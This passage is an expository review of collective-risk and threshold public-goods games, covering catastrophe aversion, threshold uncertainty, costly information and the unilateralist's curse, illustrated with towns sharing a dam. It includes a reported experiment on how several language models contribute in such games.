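Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, at first seem to contradict these results. They recruited 1,280 American adults online and put them in groups of 40. Each person decided once how many points, up to 20, to give to a common project, which doubled the total and divided it equally among the group, so a giver got back only 0.05 points for each point given. A quarter of the participants faced no threat. The others started with 60 points and had a 2.5% chance of losing 40 of them. In one version each person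 ran this risk separately, in another either the whole group lost or nobody did, and in a third exactly one group member lost.

People gave 11.8 points on average without a threat and slightly more with one, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 1.8 points. Whether members would suffer alone or together also made no difference.

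The important difference from Milinski's game is that no contribution could prevent the loss. A person who gave 20 points faced the same 2.5% risk as one who gave nothing, so even an enormous $K$ would have cancelled out of the comparison. It might also have mattered that the average loss was only 1 point, that there was no target to reach, and that nobody could respond to what others had given. So the experiment is good evidence that danger alone does not make people more generous, but it provides no evidence about whether they will contribute to avert one.

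In a smaller finding, Bilancini and colleagues report that people who described themselves as more willing to take risks gave more. They do not find this surprising, because a person who gives does poorly if the rest of the group does not give. When giving means relying on others in this way, cautious people have a reason to keep their money.

Talking seems to help with this fear. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups in a collective-risk game did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even without binding pledges. Committed free riders were unaffected; the benefit came from players already inclined to contribute, who became less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

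### Imitation and small groups

The players so far have been trying to work out what to do. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, consider a population that mostly imitates. Their model repeatedly forms groups of $N$ at random. Cooperators pay a fraction $c$ of their endowment and defectors pay nothing. If a group has fewer than $M$ cooperators, its members lose what they have with probability $r$. Players then tend to copy those who have done better. In a large population, cooperation spreads when a player's chance of being pivotal, given by the same formula as for the towns, is greater than $c/r$, which Santos and Pacheco call the cost-to-risk ratio. If this ratio is higher than the chance of being pivotal can ever be, cooperation always dies out. If it is lower, there is a tipping point, as in the ten-town example, above which cooperation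 grows until it reaches a stable share of the population. For groups of six that need three cooperators, with a contribution of a tenth of the endowment, the results are:

| Risk $r$ | Tipping point | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 0% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% |
| 1 | 12% | 74% |

A higher risk makes cooperation easier to start and more common once it has started. A catastrophe penalty has the same effect. A penalty $K$ of four times the endowment acts like a fivefold increase in the risk $r$, and it lowers the minimum risk at which cooperation can survive from 29% to about 6%. But there is still a tipping point, so a population of defectors keeps defecting unless something pushes it past that point.

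In a small population, chance can be enough to shift the majority to cooperation. Santos and Pacheco simulated 50 players who occasionally made mistakes or tried something new. When the risk was high, cooperators were in the majority most of the time, wherever the population had started. However, Fontanari (2024), in *Cooperation in the face of crisis*, found that cooperators eventually die out in finite populations where everyone can end up with the same strategy and stay there, although at high risk the time this takes grows exponentially with population size.

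Larger groups do worse in this model because each member is less likely to be pivotal. If half the group must cooperate and a contribution again costs a tenth of the endowment, cooperation can survive only above these risks:

| Group size | $K = 0$ | $K$ = four times the endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.5% | 4.5% |
| 12 | 42% | 8.5% |
| 48 | 86% | 17% |

Santos and Pacheco conclude that many regional climate agreements may work better than one world summit. They also find that cooperation does better in networks with both large and small groups. When the threshold is fixed, large groups coordinate more easily, and their well-connected cooperators can set an example for the small groups.

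*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies almost the same model to ethical guidelines for AI research. The players are researchers in groups such as laboratories and university departments, and each can follow a guideline at some cost or ignore it. The model splits the danger into a perceived probability $r$ and a perceived magnitude $m$, the share of the endowment that a failed group would lose. These affect behaviour only through their product $rm$. Cooperation does better when $rm$ is high, the cost is low and the group is small.

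LaCroix and Mohseni explain the effect of group size by comparing two extremes. In a group of one, a cooperator always succeeds and a defector always fails, so cooperators do better and others copy them. A very large group has almost the same mix of members as the whole population, so all such groups succeed or fail together, and defectors do better within them because they keep what they would have contributed. Small groups are closer to the first case because a cooperator's own choice noticeably improves its group's chance of success.

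They therefore recommend small, decentralised agreements that researchers can choose to join, and advise against bundling many demands into one. This advice is useful when each group's efforts protect that group, as in both models, where every group faces its own catastrophe. But towns below a single dam share the same danger, however they are grouped. Small groups can motivate their members more easily, but someone still has to make sure that the groups together do enough. If the dam is safe only when ten separate groups of towns all finish their parts of the repair, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%.

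LaCroix and Mohseni stress that people should estimate the danger accurately, but suggest that overstating it may do less harm than understating it, since failing to cooperate when it matters is the worse mistake. That follows in their model, where the only choices are to contribute or not, but not for towns that can also build walls. A town that has heard an exaggerated account of the flood needs more trust in its neighbours before it will rely on a joint repair. Their measure of magnitude also goes no higher than the loss of the whole endowment. In the terms used here, they assume that $K$ is zero, so their results probably understate how much a real aversion to catastrophe would help.

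Both models hold the risk and the cost fixed while behaviour changes. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lets all three affect one another. Defection raises the risk and the cost of cooperating, and cooperation lowers both. Under some conditions, the population can settle into stable cooperation. But the worst outcome, with no cooperation and the highest risk and cost, is always stable, and which outcome occurs depends on the starting levels of cooperation, risk and cost. So even when failure to cooperate increases the danger, the growing danger may not lead the group to cooperate.

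### Language models that pay at any risk

Huynh and colleagues tested whether language models adjust to the danger. They ran 3,950 games, using Milinski's rules, with one model from each of five companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. They chose models of the kind that companies might deploy as agents in large numbers, and the last two were versions that do not reason at length before answering. In the first set of games, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk, from zero to certainty:

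| Model | Average payment at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected winnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

A group that always made the best choice would have averaged 25.5 per player. Gemini and Grok both had perfect success rates, but Grok's copies kept contributing to pools that were already full and ended up with a quarter as much as Gemini's.

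All the models except Grok paid roughly an equal share at every positive risk, and their average payments below and above a 50% risk differed by at most 0.2 units. Strong aversion to catastrophe could explain this, since a player with a $K$ of at least 160 has reason to pay 20 at every risk from 10% upwards. But no value of $K$ gives a player reason to pay when the risk is zero, and four of the five models still paid. The exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk and about 20 at 10%, as a very cautious player would.

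The wording of the task explained part of this behaviour. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own cash payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk, but still paid about 20 at 10%. Only Luna then clearly responded to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. Removing moral language such as "must" had much less effect. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and Luna could usually identify which plan had the higher average payoff at a given risk, but this ability hardly affected what they paid under the original instructions.

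Testing a group of identical copies at a single high risk would not have revealed any of this. A model that weighs the danger and expects its partners to do the same will contribute 2 units a round when the risk is 90%, but so will a model that divides the target by the number of players and rounds and contributes the result whatever happens. Six copies of either model will reach the target. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change the risk, replace the partners or remove the reason for contributing.

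Huynh and colleagues did this with five partners scripted to follow fixed rules. If all five always paid nothing, the target was out of reach, and if they always paid 4, they met it without help, so the best reply in both cases was to pay nothing. No model consistently did so. The models played only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be paying an equal share. With partners who always paid 4, Grok went on to pay an average of 16.2 units after the pool had reached the target. A model might reasonably pay at first to find out how its partners behave, but that cannot explain payments made after the target was met. The models had to add up the pool themselves, so some of this waste may have been due to bad arithmetic.

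The timing of payments mattered as much as the total. In an evolutionary simulation of the ten-round game, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, found that players who held back early and then made up the difference outcompeted those who paid an equal share every round. Qwen's copies did the reverse, typically paying 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, and then almost all paid nothing in the tenth. Nearly every group failed after paying most of the amount needed to succeed.

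One such player could make a group of reliable ones fail. Six copies of Gemini never missed the target, but when a copy of Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. When mixed groups entered the last round needing just one more round of equal shares to reach the target, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92% of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen would have reached the target if every Qwen copy that contributed nothing in the last round had contributed 2 instead.

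Qwen's habit could nevertheless spread by imitation. By skipping the last round, it finished with more than its partners even when it had caused the group to fail. Huynh and colleagues used the results to simulate players who copied higher earners. In a population of six, which formed a single group, Qwen came to dominate. At a 90% risk, only 47% of those games reached the target, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk, because a player in a failed group could see others doing better in successful ones.

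This also shows why a player should compare its payoff with what it would have had under a different choice, not with what its neighbours earn. Santos and Pacheco remark that rational players in a one-off game would defect, because defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same group. But if a pivotal cooperator defects, the group fails and everyone is at risk, so the player does not get what the defectors were earning while it cooperated.

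Groups that had paid a little more than necessary coped much better with Qwen. Copies of Claude paid nearly 21 units each, which left a margin of about 5, so groups made up mostly of Claude could usually absorb a missed payment. The equilibrium analysis treats any margin as waste because it assumes that everyone reliably does as expected. Suppose instead that a player's five partners have paid on time so far, but each has a 5% chance of skipping the last round. If all six plan to pay exactly equal shares, the group has a 77% chance of success. An extra 2 units from the player would let the group survive one missed payment and raise its chance to 98%. At a 90% risk, this raises the player's own expected winnings from 15.9 to 17.6, even with $K = 0$. With $K = 160$, the extra 2 units are worth about 31 units of utility. Each player would still prefer someone else to pay for the margin, but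 a catastrophe-averse player who cannot be sure that anyone else will should pay for it alone.

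## When the point of catastrophe is uncertain

Players in the collective-risk game know that they need exactly 120 units, but the towns may not know how much work their dam needs. If the towns know the threshold and the others have covered all but the last unit, that unit is worth the whole of $L$ to the town that pays for it. Uncertainty spreads this value over every unit that might be the last one needed, so each unit may be worth less to a town than it costs.

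### What one more unit is worth

Suppose that each of ten towns can pay for up to ten units of repair work, at a cost of 1 per unit. Engineers think that the dam needs between 1 and 100 units, with every number equally likely, and it will certainly burst if it gets too few. In general, if the threshold is equally likely to be any of $W$ values, each extra unit within that range lowers the chance of a burst by $1/W$. That is worth $L/W$ to the town that pays and $NL/W$ to the group. If $c$ is the cost of one unit, a town that considers only itself should pay when

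$$\frac{L}{W} > c.$$

With $N = 10$, $W = 100$ and $L = 50$, each unit is worth 0.5 to the town that buys it and 5 to the valley, so every town free-rides. At $L = 200$, a unit is worth 2 to its buyer, and each town should pay whatever the others do. One town's expected utilities are:

| | $L = 50$ | $L = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| All ten towns pay 10 | −10 | −10 |
| The other nine pay, this town doesn't | −5 | −20 |
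| Only this town pays | −55 | −190 |
| Nobody pays | −50 | −200 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, and remains one as long as $L$ is between 10 and 100. Below 10, the repair isn't worth its cost even to the whole valley. Above 100, the towns fear catastrophe enough that the dilemma ends, as it did for the two towns whose payments each removed one percentage point of risk.

But if the dam needs between 101 and 200 units and each town can pay for up to 20, a town that pays alone achieves nothing. In that case, the towns are in a stag hunt at $L = 200$.

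### Uncertain location and uncertain damage

Uncertainty about how bad the flood would be is much less of a problem than uncertainty about the threshold. If $L$ is equally likely to be 100 or 300, a town that maximises expected utility acts as if it were 200, and the last unit needed to reach a known threshold is still well worth buying. Uncertain damage may affect a country's decision to join a treaty, but it gives nobody a reason to stop just short of a known target.

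Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of uncertainty in an experiment with 400 students, who played in groups of ten. Each student could add up to ten cheap chips, at 0.10 euros each, and ten expensive ones, at 1 euro each, to a common pool. Every chip paid each member of the group 0.05 euros, and everyone lost a further sum if the pool fell short of the threshold. Before paying, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges. Ten groups played under each set of conditions:

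| Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 | 155.5 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 | 77.2 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 | 79.9 |

In each of the two groups that missed a known threshold, one player gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, only four of 20 groups had any chance of success, and a computerised spinning wheel set the threshold too high for all four.

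The students' incentives explain most of this. With a range of 100 chips, an expensive chip returned 0.20 euros to its buyer (the 0.05 euro payment plus a 0.15 euro fall in the expected loss) and 2 euros to the group.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three narrower ranges. They calculated that buying an expensive chip would stop being worthwhile for a player once the range was wider than 15.8 chips:

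| Chips needed | Buyer's return on a €1 chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Average pool | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the pool | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

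The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30% chance of success, while no group in the 140–160 condition had any chance. Pledges also became less reliable as the range widened, even though players facing the widest range proposed the highest targets. A town should therefore trust its neighbours' promises less if the neighbours would gain by breaking them.

These students stood to lose only 15 euros, which is not a catastrophe. A player who considered that loss as bad as losing 95 euros would have had reason to join a full effort even at the widest range. However, it would still have been an equilibrium for nobody to pay, as in the valley when the dam needs more than 100 units.

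Later evidence is less bleak. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had groups of five play over ten rounds, with 90% of each player's remaining tokens at stake. Every group reached 100 tokens when that was the known threshold, and 80% still did when the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150. The groups with the uncertain threshold gave about as much as would maximise their joint winnings, far more than self-interested players would be expected to give. Being able to see each other's payments and pledge again halfway through may have helped them. Uncertainty did more damage when the task was harder, even though the stakes were the same. When the threshold was known to be 150 tokens, 64% of groups reached that amount, compared with 28% when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

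Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* that uncertainty about the threshold did the most harm when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups coped better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

### When wider uncertainty raises contributions

McBride (2006), in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*, proved that greater uncertainty about the threshold makes people contribute more if the shared benefit is valuable enough. That result seems to contradict these experiments.

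Take five towns that can each make one payment of 1. The dam needs three payments on average, but the range of possible thresholds may be wider or narrower. In McBride's model, the largest number of towns that pay in equilibrium is:

| Catastrophe loss $L$ | Exactly 3 needed | 2 to 4 needed | 1 to 5 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When the dam needs exactly three payments, a fourth is wasted. When it may need four, the fourth town has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal, which is enough if $L$ is above 3. Widening the range to five values cuts that chance to one in five, but a fifth payment might now matter too. The towns pay up to the top of the range as long as $L/W$ exceeds $c$, so widening the range raises payments until $W$ passes $L/c$, when they collapse. Contributions in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups followed the same pattern,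 although the small rise between the first two conditions could easily have been due to chance.

Nitzan and Romano reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990). They found that when the cost of a public good is uncertain, groups often provide too little of it in every Nash equilibrium, and always do if the uncertainty is great enough. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they also found that the first increases in uncertainty often raise contributions, as McBride notes in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (2004), an earlier version of the 2006 paper. Catastrophe-averse agents have a large $L$, so they can face a wide range of uncertainty before contributions begin to collapse.

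But this depends on how an agent's utility function represents its aversion. A large fixed $L$ makes a town willing to pay at a lower chance of being pivotal. McBride points out that risk aversion from a curved utility function makes people worry less about making a redundant payment and more about paying for something that fails anyway. If the function is curved enough, a town needs a higher chance of being pivotal before it pays, for much the same reason that a maximin town refuses to pay for a repair that might fail.

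The laboratory evidence for McBride's prediction is weak. In *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, McBride (2010) put students in groups of five and offered each member a prize, worth three or six times the cost of contributing, if enough of them contributed. Changing the number of contributors needed from exactly 3 to anywhere from 1 to 5 should have cut contributions from 3 to 0 for the small prize and raised them from 3 to 5 for the large one. In the later rounds, average contributions fell from 2.67 to 2.30 for the small prize and rose from 3.43 to 3.56 for the large one. Students were more likely to contribute when their stated expectations implied a higher chance that their contribution would decide the outcome, but about a third of their decisions did not fit the rule. An agent should not count on its partners to respond to a wider range as the model predicts, even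 if it would do so itself.

### Paying to learn the threshold

Towns could hire a surveyor to find out how much work the dam needs. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an agent whose only choice is whether to contribute, learning this threshold is never worth more than the cost of contributing.

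For example, suppose the dam needs between one and five payments, and one town knows that exactly three others will pay. Its own payment matters only if the dam needs four. At $L = 4$ the town would not pay without a survey. With a survey, it would pay in the one case in five where that saves the dam, for an average gain of $(4 - 1)/5 = 0.6$. At $L = 100$ the town would pay anyway, so the survey only saves it from wasting a payment of 1 in the other four cases, which is worth 0.8 on average. At $L = 10{,}000$ the survey is still worth only 0.8, so a very frightened town should pay without one.

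The limit no longer applies if the town can buy a wall. If $L = 100$ and a perfect wall costs 5, a town without a survey should build the wall. With a survey, it could do nothing if the dam needs three payments or fewer, pay if it needs four, and build only if it needs five. Its average cost would fall from 5 to 1.2, so the survey is worth 3.8, nearly four times the cost of contributing. The survey is worth more here because the town learns when it can safely rely on its neighbours.

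Fernández Domingos and colleagues also simulated populations whose members imitate successful players. In groups of eight, where contributing cost a tenth of a player's endowment, information priced at a hundredth of the endowment helped groups succeed at nearly every level of risk, but information priced at a tenth made them less successful. The simulated buyers followed crude rules, such as contributing whenever the group needed at least four contributors, and did not consider whether their own contribution would decide whether the group succeeded. Although cheap information helped their groups, the buyers would have earned more by always contributing or never contributing, even if the information had been free.

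When buyers shared what they had learned, cooperation emerged at lower levels of risk, because one informed player could guide the whole group. Each player then preferred that someone else buy the information, as in a volunteer's dilemma. Sharing also let false reports spread, and these did the most damage when they came from well-connected players, though groups recovered once the false sources were gone. Experiments with people support the case for making research visible. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) found that letting players buy private signals about a threshold raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, and letting them see who had bought a signal raised it by another 11.

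A survey can be worth far more to the valley than to any one town. In the first example, with $L = 50$ and a range of 1 to 100 units, nobody pays and the flood costs the ten towns 500 in total. If they knew the threshold and coordinated, they would pay about 50 on average and save 450. At $L = 200$ they already pay for all 100 units, so a survey would save them only about 50. Towns that fear the flood moderately therefore have the most to gain from a joint survey.

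A survey that narrows the range too little may change nothing. At $L = 50$, cutting the range from 100 units to 60 raises the private return on a unit from 0.5 to 0.83, but each town is still better off not paying. Hurlstone and colleagues report that, in their previous experiment, a warning that narrowed the range by 70% had no effect, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe more than doubled when the warning narrowed it by 90%.

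The timing of a warning also matters. In their newer experiment, the warning came after five of the ten rounds and also revealed that the threshold was higher than expected. Contributions rose sharply, but only 36% of groups with the more precise warning reached 150 tokens, not significantly more than the 28% of groups that had faced the 100–200 range from the start. The researchers calculated that even a group that had played well until then would have needed to contribute 95 of the 100 tokens it could still give to be sure of success.

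### When the risk itself is uncertain

Agents may know the threshold but not how likely disaster is if they miss it. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty and adaptive strategy*, model this with a risk $r$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 in each game. Some players always contribute and some never do. Others pay to observe $r$ and contribute only if it reaches their tolerance level. When observation cost little and these players tolerated little risk, cooperation was higher than in a population without them. When they tolerated a lot, cooperation was lower, because they mostly used the information to decide not to contribute. Raising the cost of observation then increased cooperation, since fewer players adopted the strategy.

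A catastrophe-averse player should have a very low tolerance, and so has little reason to incur the cost of observing $r$. If a player is sure to be pivotal, contributing is worthwhile whenever $r$ is above $c/L$. Observing $r$ helps only when it is below $c/L$, and saves $c^2/(2L)$ on average. With a contribution of $c = 0.1$, the observation is worth 0.005 at $L = 1$ and 0.001 at $L = 5$.

### How large a margin to pay for

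Contributing only enough to meet the expected threshold can leave a large risk of catastrophe. If the dam needs between 41 and 60 units, a town with $L = 50$ gains 2.5 in expected utility from each unit it adds within that range. The towns should contribute 60 units in total, since stopping at 50 leaves an even chance of a flood. When every value in a range is equally likely, agents should either cover the whole range or add no margin.

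More often, values near the middle are likelier than those at the edges. A town should then keep adding units until

$$L\,f(Q) = c,$$

where $Q$ is the total paid by all the towns and $f(Q)$ is the probability that the next unit is the one that saves the dam. For the group as a whole, $NL$ replaces $L$. Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve centred on 50 units, and the towns have already paid for 50. The margins beyond that are:

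| | Standard deviation 10: one town's choice | Standard deviation 10: best for ten towns | Standard deviation 20: one town's choice | Standard deviation 20: best for ten towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 50$ | 12 | 24 | 0 | 43 |
| $L = 1{,}000$ | 27 | 35 | 49 | 65 |

Doubling the uncertainty eliminates the margin that a town would choose on its own if $L = 50$, but nearly doubles it if $L = 1{,}000$. In both cases, the towns would do better to agree on a larger margin. When the standard deviation is 10, estimates of $L$ that differ twentyfold give best joint margins only 11 units apart.

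If towns can buy walls, a large margin can also keep frightened towns in the joint effort. Suppose a perfect wall costs 20, the standard deviation is 10 and the towns split the repair bill equally. A town with $L = 1{,}000$ should join only if the margin is at least 23 units. With a smaller margin, it should build the wall, even if it trusts every neighbour to pay in full.

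## When acting alone could cause the catastrophe

One town acting alone can save the valley in the volunteer's dilemma, but it may flood the valley by opening the old sluice. Opening the sluice would lower the water safely if the dam is sound, but would collapse the dam if it is weak. Suppose that any of the ten towns can open it and that they all want what is best for the valley. The danger then comes from honest mistakes about the dam, not from towns striking first out of fear of their neighbours.

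Each town inspects the dam for itself. If the dam is weak, and each town independently has a probability $p$ of wrongly deciding to open the sluice, the chance that at least one of $N$ towns does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

At $p = 0.05$, ten towns destroy a weak dam 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The towns may judge the dam well on average, but the most optimistic one decides for all. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin expected the rabbits to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

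Greater aversion to catastrophe makes each town more careful. Suppose the towns initially think there is a 10% chance that the dam is weak. A safe opening is worth 1 to each town, and a collapse costs each of them $L$. Inspections give readings with bell-curve errors, and a sound dam reads two standard deviations higher on average than a weak one. At $L = 33$, a town acting on its own judgement opens the sluice if it puts the chance of a collapse below 1 in 34, and it wrongly opens the sluice of a weak dam 5% of the time. At $L = 210$, the threshold falls to 1 in 211 and the error rate to 0.5%. Ten of these more cautious towns destroy a weak dam only 5% of the time, but 200 of them destroy it 63% of the time.

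A cautious town also does nothing to restrain a reckless one. If nine towns each have a 0.5% error rate and the tenth has a 30% error rate, a weak dam has a 33% chance of collapse.

### Assuming that the others have held back

A rational town can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its choice changes the outcome only if the other nine leave the sluice shut, so it should estimate the value of opening the sluice assuming that they do. If nine towns have inspected the dam and decided not to open the sluice, their decisions are evidence that the dam is weak.

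Let $a_S$ be the chance that another town holds back when the dam is sound, and $a_W$ the chance that it does so when the dam is weak. The town should open the sluice if

$$\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{weak})} \times \left(\frac{a_S}{a_W}\right)^{N-1} > L,$$

where the two probabilities come from the town's own evidence. Towns hold back more often when the dam is weak, so $a_S/a_W$ is below 1, and each additional town lowers the odds further. How far they fall depends on how the other towns decide. With ten towns and $L = 33$, a town should open the sluice only if its own evidence puts the chance of a collapse below these levels:

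| How the other nine decide | Highest acceptable chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| They never open the sluice, whatever they find | 1 in 34 |
| They make the same correction | about 1 in 310 |
| They act on their own judgement | about 1 in 190,000 |

In the last case, nine towns have declined to open the sluice, though they would readily have opened it if the dam were sound. If all ten towns make the correction, their chance of destroying a weak dam falls from 40% to 3%. If the dam is sound, one of them still opens the sluice 92% of the time.

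Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example in which an initiative is equally likely to be good or bad and each agent's estimate of its value has a typical error of 1. A single agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of two agents should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is at least 1. They compare this to a rational bidder lowering a bid to allow for the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder to have overestimated the prize. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) applied the same reasoning to juries that must be unanimous, where a vote to acquit matters only if everyone else votes to convict.

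The correction works less well when the evidence is crude. Suppose any one of fifteen scientists can publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, with the benefit and harm equally large. Each has only a favourable or unfavourable impression of the paper, which is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful paper gets out 99% of the time. If they all stayed silent regardless, a scientist could learn nothing from the others' silence, so one with a favourable impression would have good reason to publish. In equilibrium, a rational scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then gets out 43% of the time, and a beneficial one goes unpublished 18% of the time. The scientists would do far better to hold a majority vote, which would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

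To make the correction, an agent needs to know how many others could act, how good their evidence is, whether they share its aims, whether they are making the correction too, and why they held back. If a town left the sluice shut because it never inspected the dam or could not reach the sluice, its restraint provides no evidence. If all nine towns relied on the same surveyor, their restraint provides little more evidence than one town's would.

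People often fail to make this kind of inference. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which Holt and Sherman (1994) had people bid for an object whose seller knew its value, so a seller's acceptance could be bad news about that value. Bids averaged 3.78, but a bidder who allowed for this would have offered about 3. When acceptance carried no such news, bids averaged 2.03, close to the correct 2, so the bidders could evidently handle the rest of the problem. Experienced firms may do better, since Hendricks and colleagues (2003) found that bidding in US federal auctions largely fitted the rational prediction, but few agents can gain similar experience with catastrophes.

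### Votes, deference, deliberation and vetoes

The towns have better options if they can talk. The table compares several rules for the ten towns at $L = 33$. Under the voting rules, each town votes to open the sluice if, based on its own evidence, the chance of a collapse is below 1 in 34.

| Rule | Opens the sluice when the dam is weak | Opens it when the dam is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Each town acts on its own judgement | 40% | over 99% |
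| Each assumes that the others held back | 3% | 92% |
| All defer to one town | 5% | 64% |
| Four votes needed | 0.1% | 97% |
| Six votes needed | under 0.001% | 72% |
| Any town can veto | almost never | 1% |
| The towns pool their readings | 0.04% | 99.8% |

Pooling the evidence works best, and voting works almost as well. Requiring six votes is too cautious here because the towns have already allowed for the danger in deciding how to vote. Deferring to one town removes the curse but ignores the other nine inspections. Bostrom and colleagues' example of letting the tallest person decide works for the same reason and has the same drawback.

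Giving every town a veto reverses the curse, because any town can then block a good initiative and the most pessimistic one decides. In theory the towns can correct for this. A veto matters only if the other nine approve, so each town should assume that they have, and should approve unless its own evidence puts the chance of a collapse above about 62%. If all ten did this, they would open a sound dam's sluice 91% of the time and a weak one's only 1% of the time. But a frightened town seems very unlikely to approve opening a sluice when its own inspectors think that doing so will probably destroy the valley.

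Voting is especially useful to agents strongly averse to catastrophe because it can make them confident enough to act when none would be alone. If each of the fifteen scientists wanted to be 90% sure that the paper was beneficial before publishing it, none would publish alone, because one favourable impression makes the paper only 75% likely to be beneficial. If they published whenever at least nine of them had favourable impressions, they would release 94% of beneficial papers and 0.4% of harmful ones.

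These rules are harder to apply in real cases. Agents may not know who else could act, they may still disagree after sharing everything they know, and sometimes sharing the information is the dangerous act. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who cannot hold a vote imagine one, and go ahead only if they think a majority would approve. They also recommend deferring to existing laws and customs, although deferring to national laws can recreate the curse among nations, since the most permissive country then decides. Where no suitable institution exists, agents can create one. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following year.

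Someone also has to decide who votes. If only those able to act can vote, the vote leaves out the people who would suffer the consequences and those who thought the idea so bad that they never acquired the means to carry it out. It may also include an agent that intends to go ahead whatever the result, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest there is a case for excluding such an agent.

### The case for mavericks

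Many valuable initiatives came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history does not clearly support their "principle of conformity", which asks agents to act alone less often, by enough to remove the unilateralist's curse. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing for their argument.

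They give several reasons why the successes of past mavericks may not show that defiance is wise. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm. A wider electorate, including the American public, might have supported Ellsberg. Science may have been one large gamble that happened to succeed, in which case its many successes are not independent evidence for defiance. Finally, past societies may have pressed people so hard to conform that the curse helpfully offset that pressure.

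The last reply is a large concession, because it means that removing the curse can make matters worse wherever people are already too deferential. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may conform enough by instinct, so a conscious rule would make them conform too much. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), which models how beliefs spread among researchers, challenges the view that conformity generally helps a scientific community reach the truth.

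Bostrom and colleagues partly meet this concern by asking agents to defer only in their actions and keep forming their own opinions. Votes are useful only if the voters have judged for themselves. If nine towns copy the opinion of the first, a unanimous vote to open the sluice is no more reliable than one town's inspection, and the chance of destroying a weak dam returns to 5%. An agent can also limit its deference to actions that might cause irreversible disaster. Galileo would then have had no reason to keep quiet, but deference would still apply to releasing a dangerous pathogen.

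### When agents want different things

So far the towns have disagreed only about the facts. Suppose instead that the dam is sound and they disagree about how far to lower the water. One town wants it a foot lower, the next two feet, and so on up to ten. If any town can easily lower the water and nobody can raise it again, the level will fall by ten feet. The tenth town has made no mistake, so sharing evidence or imagining the others' reasons for holding back won't change its mind.

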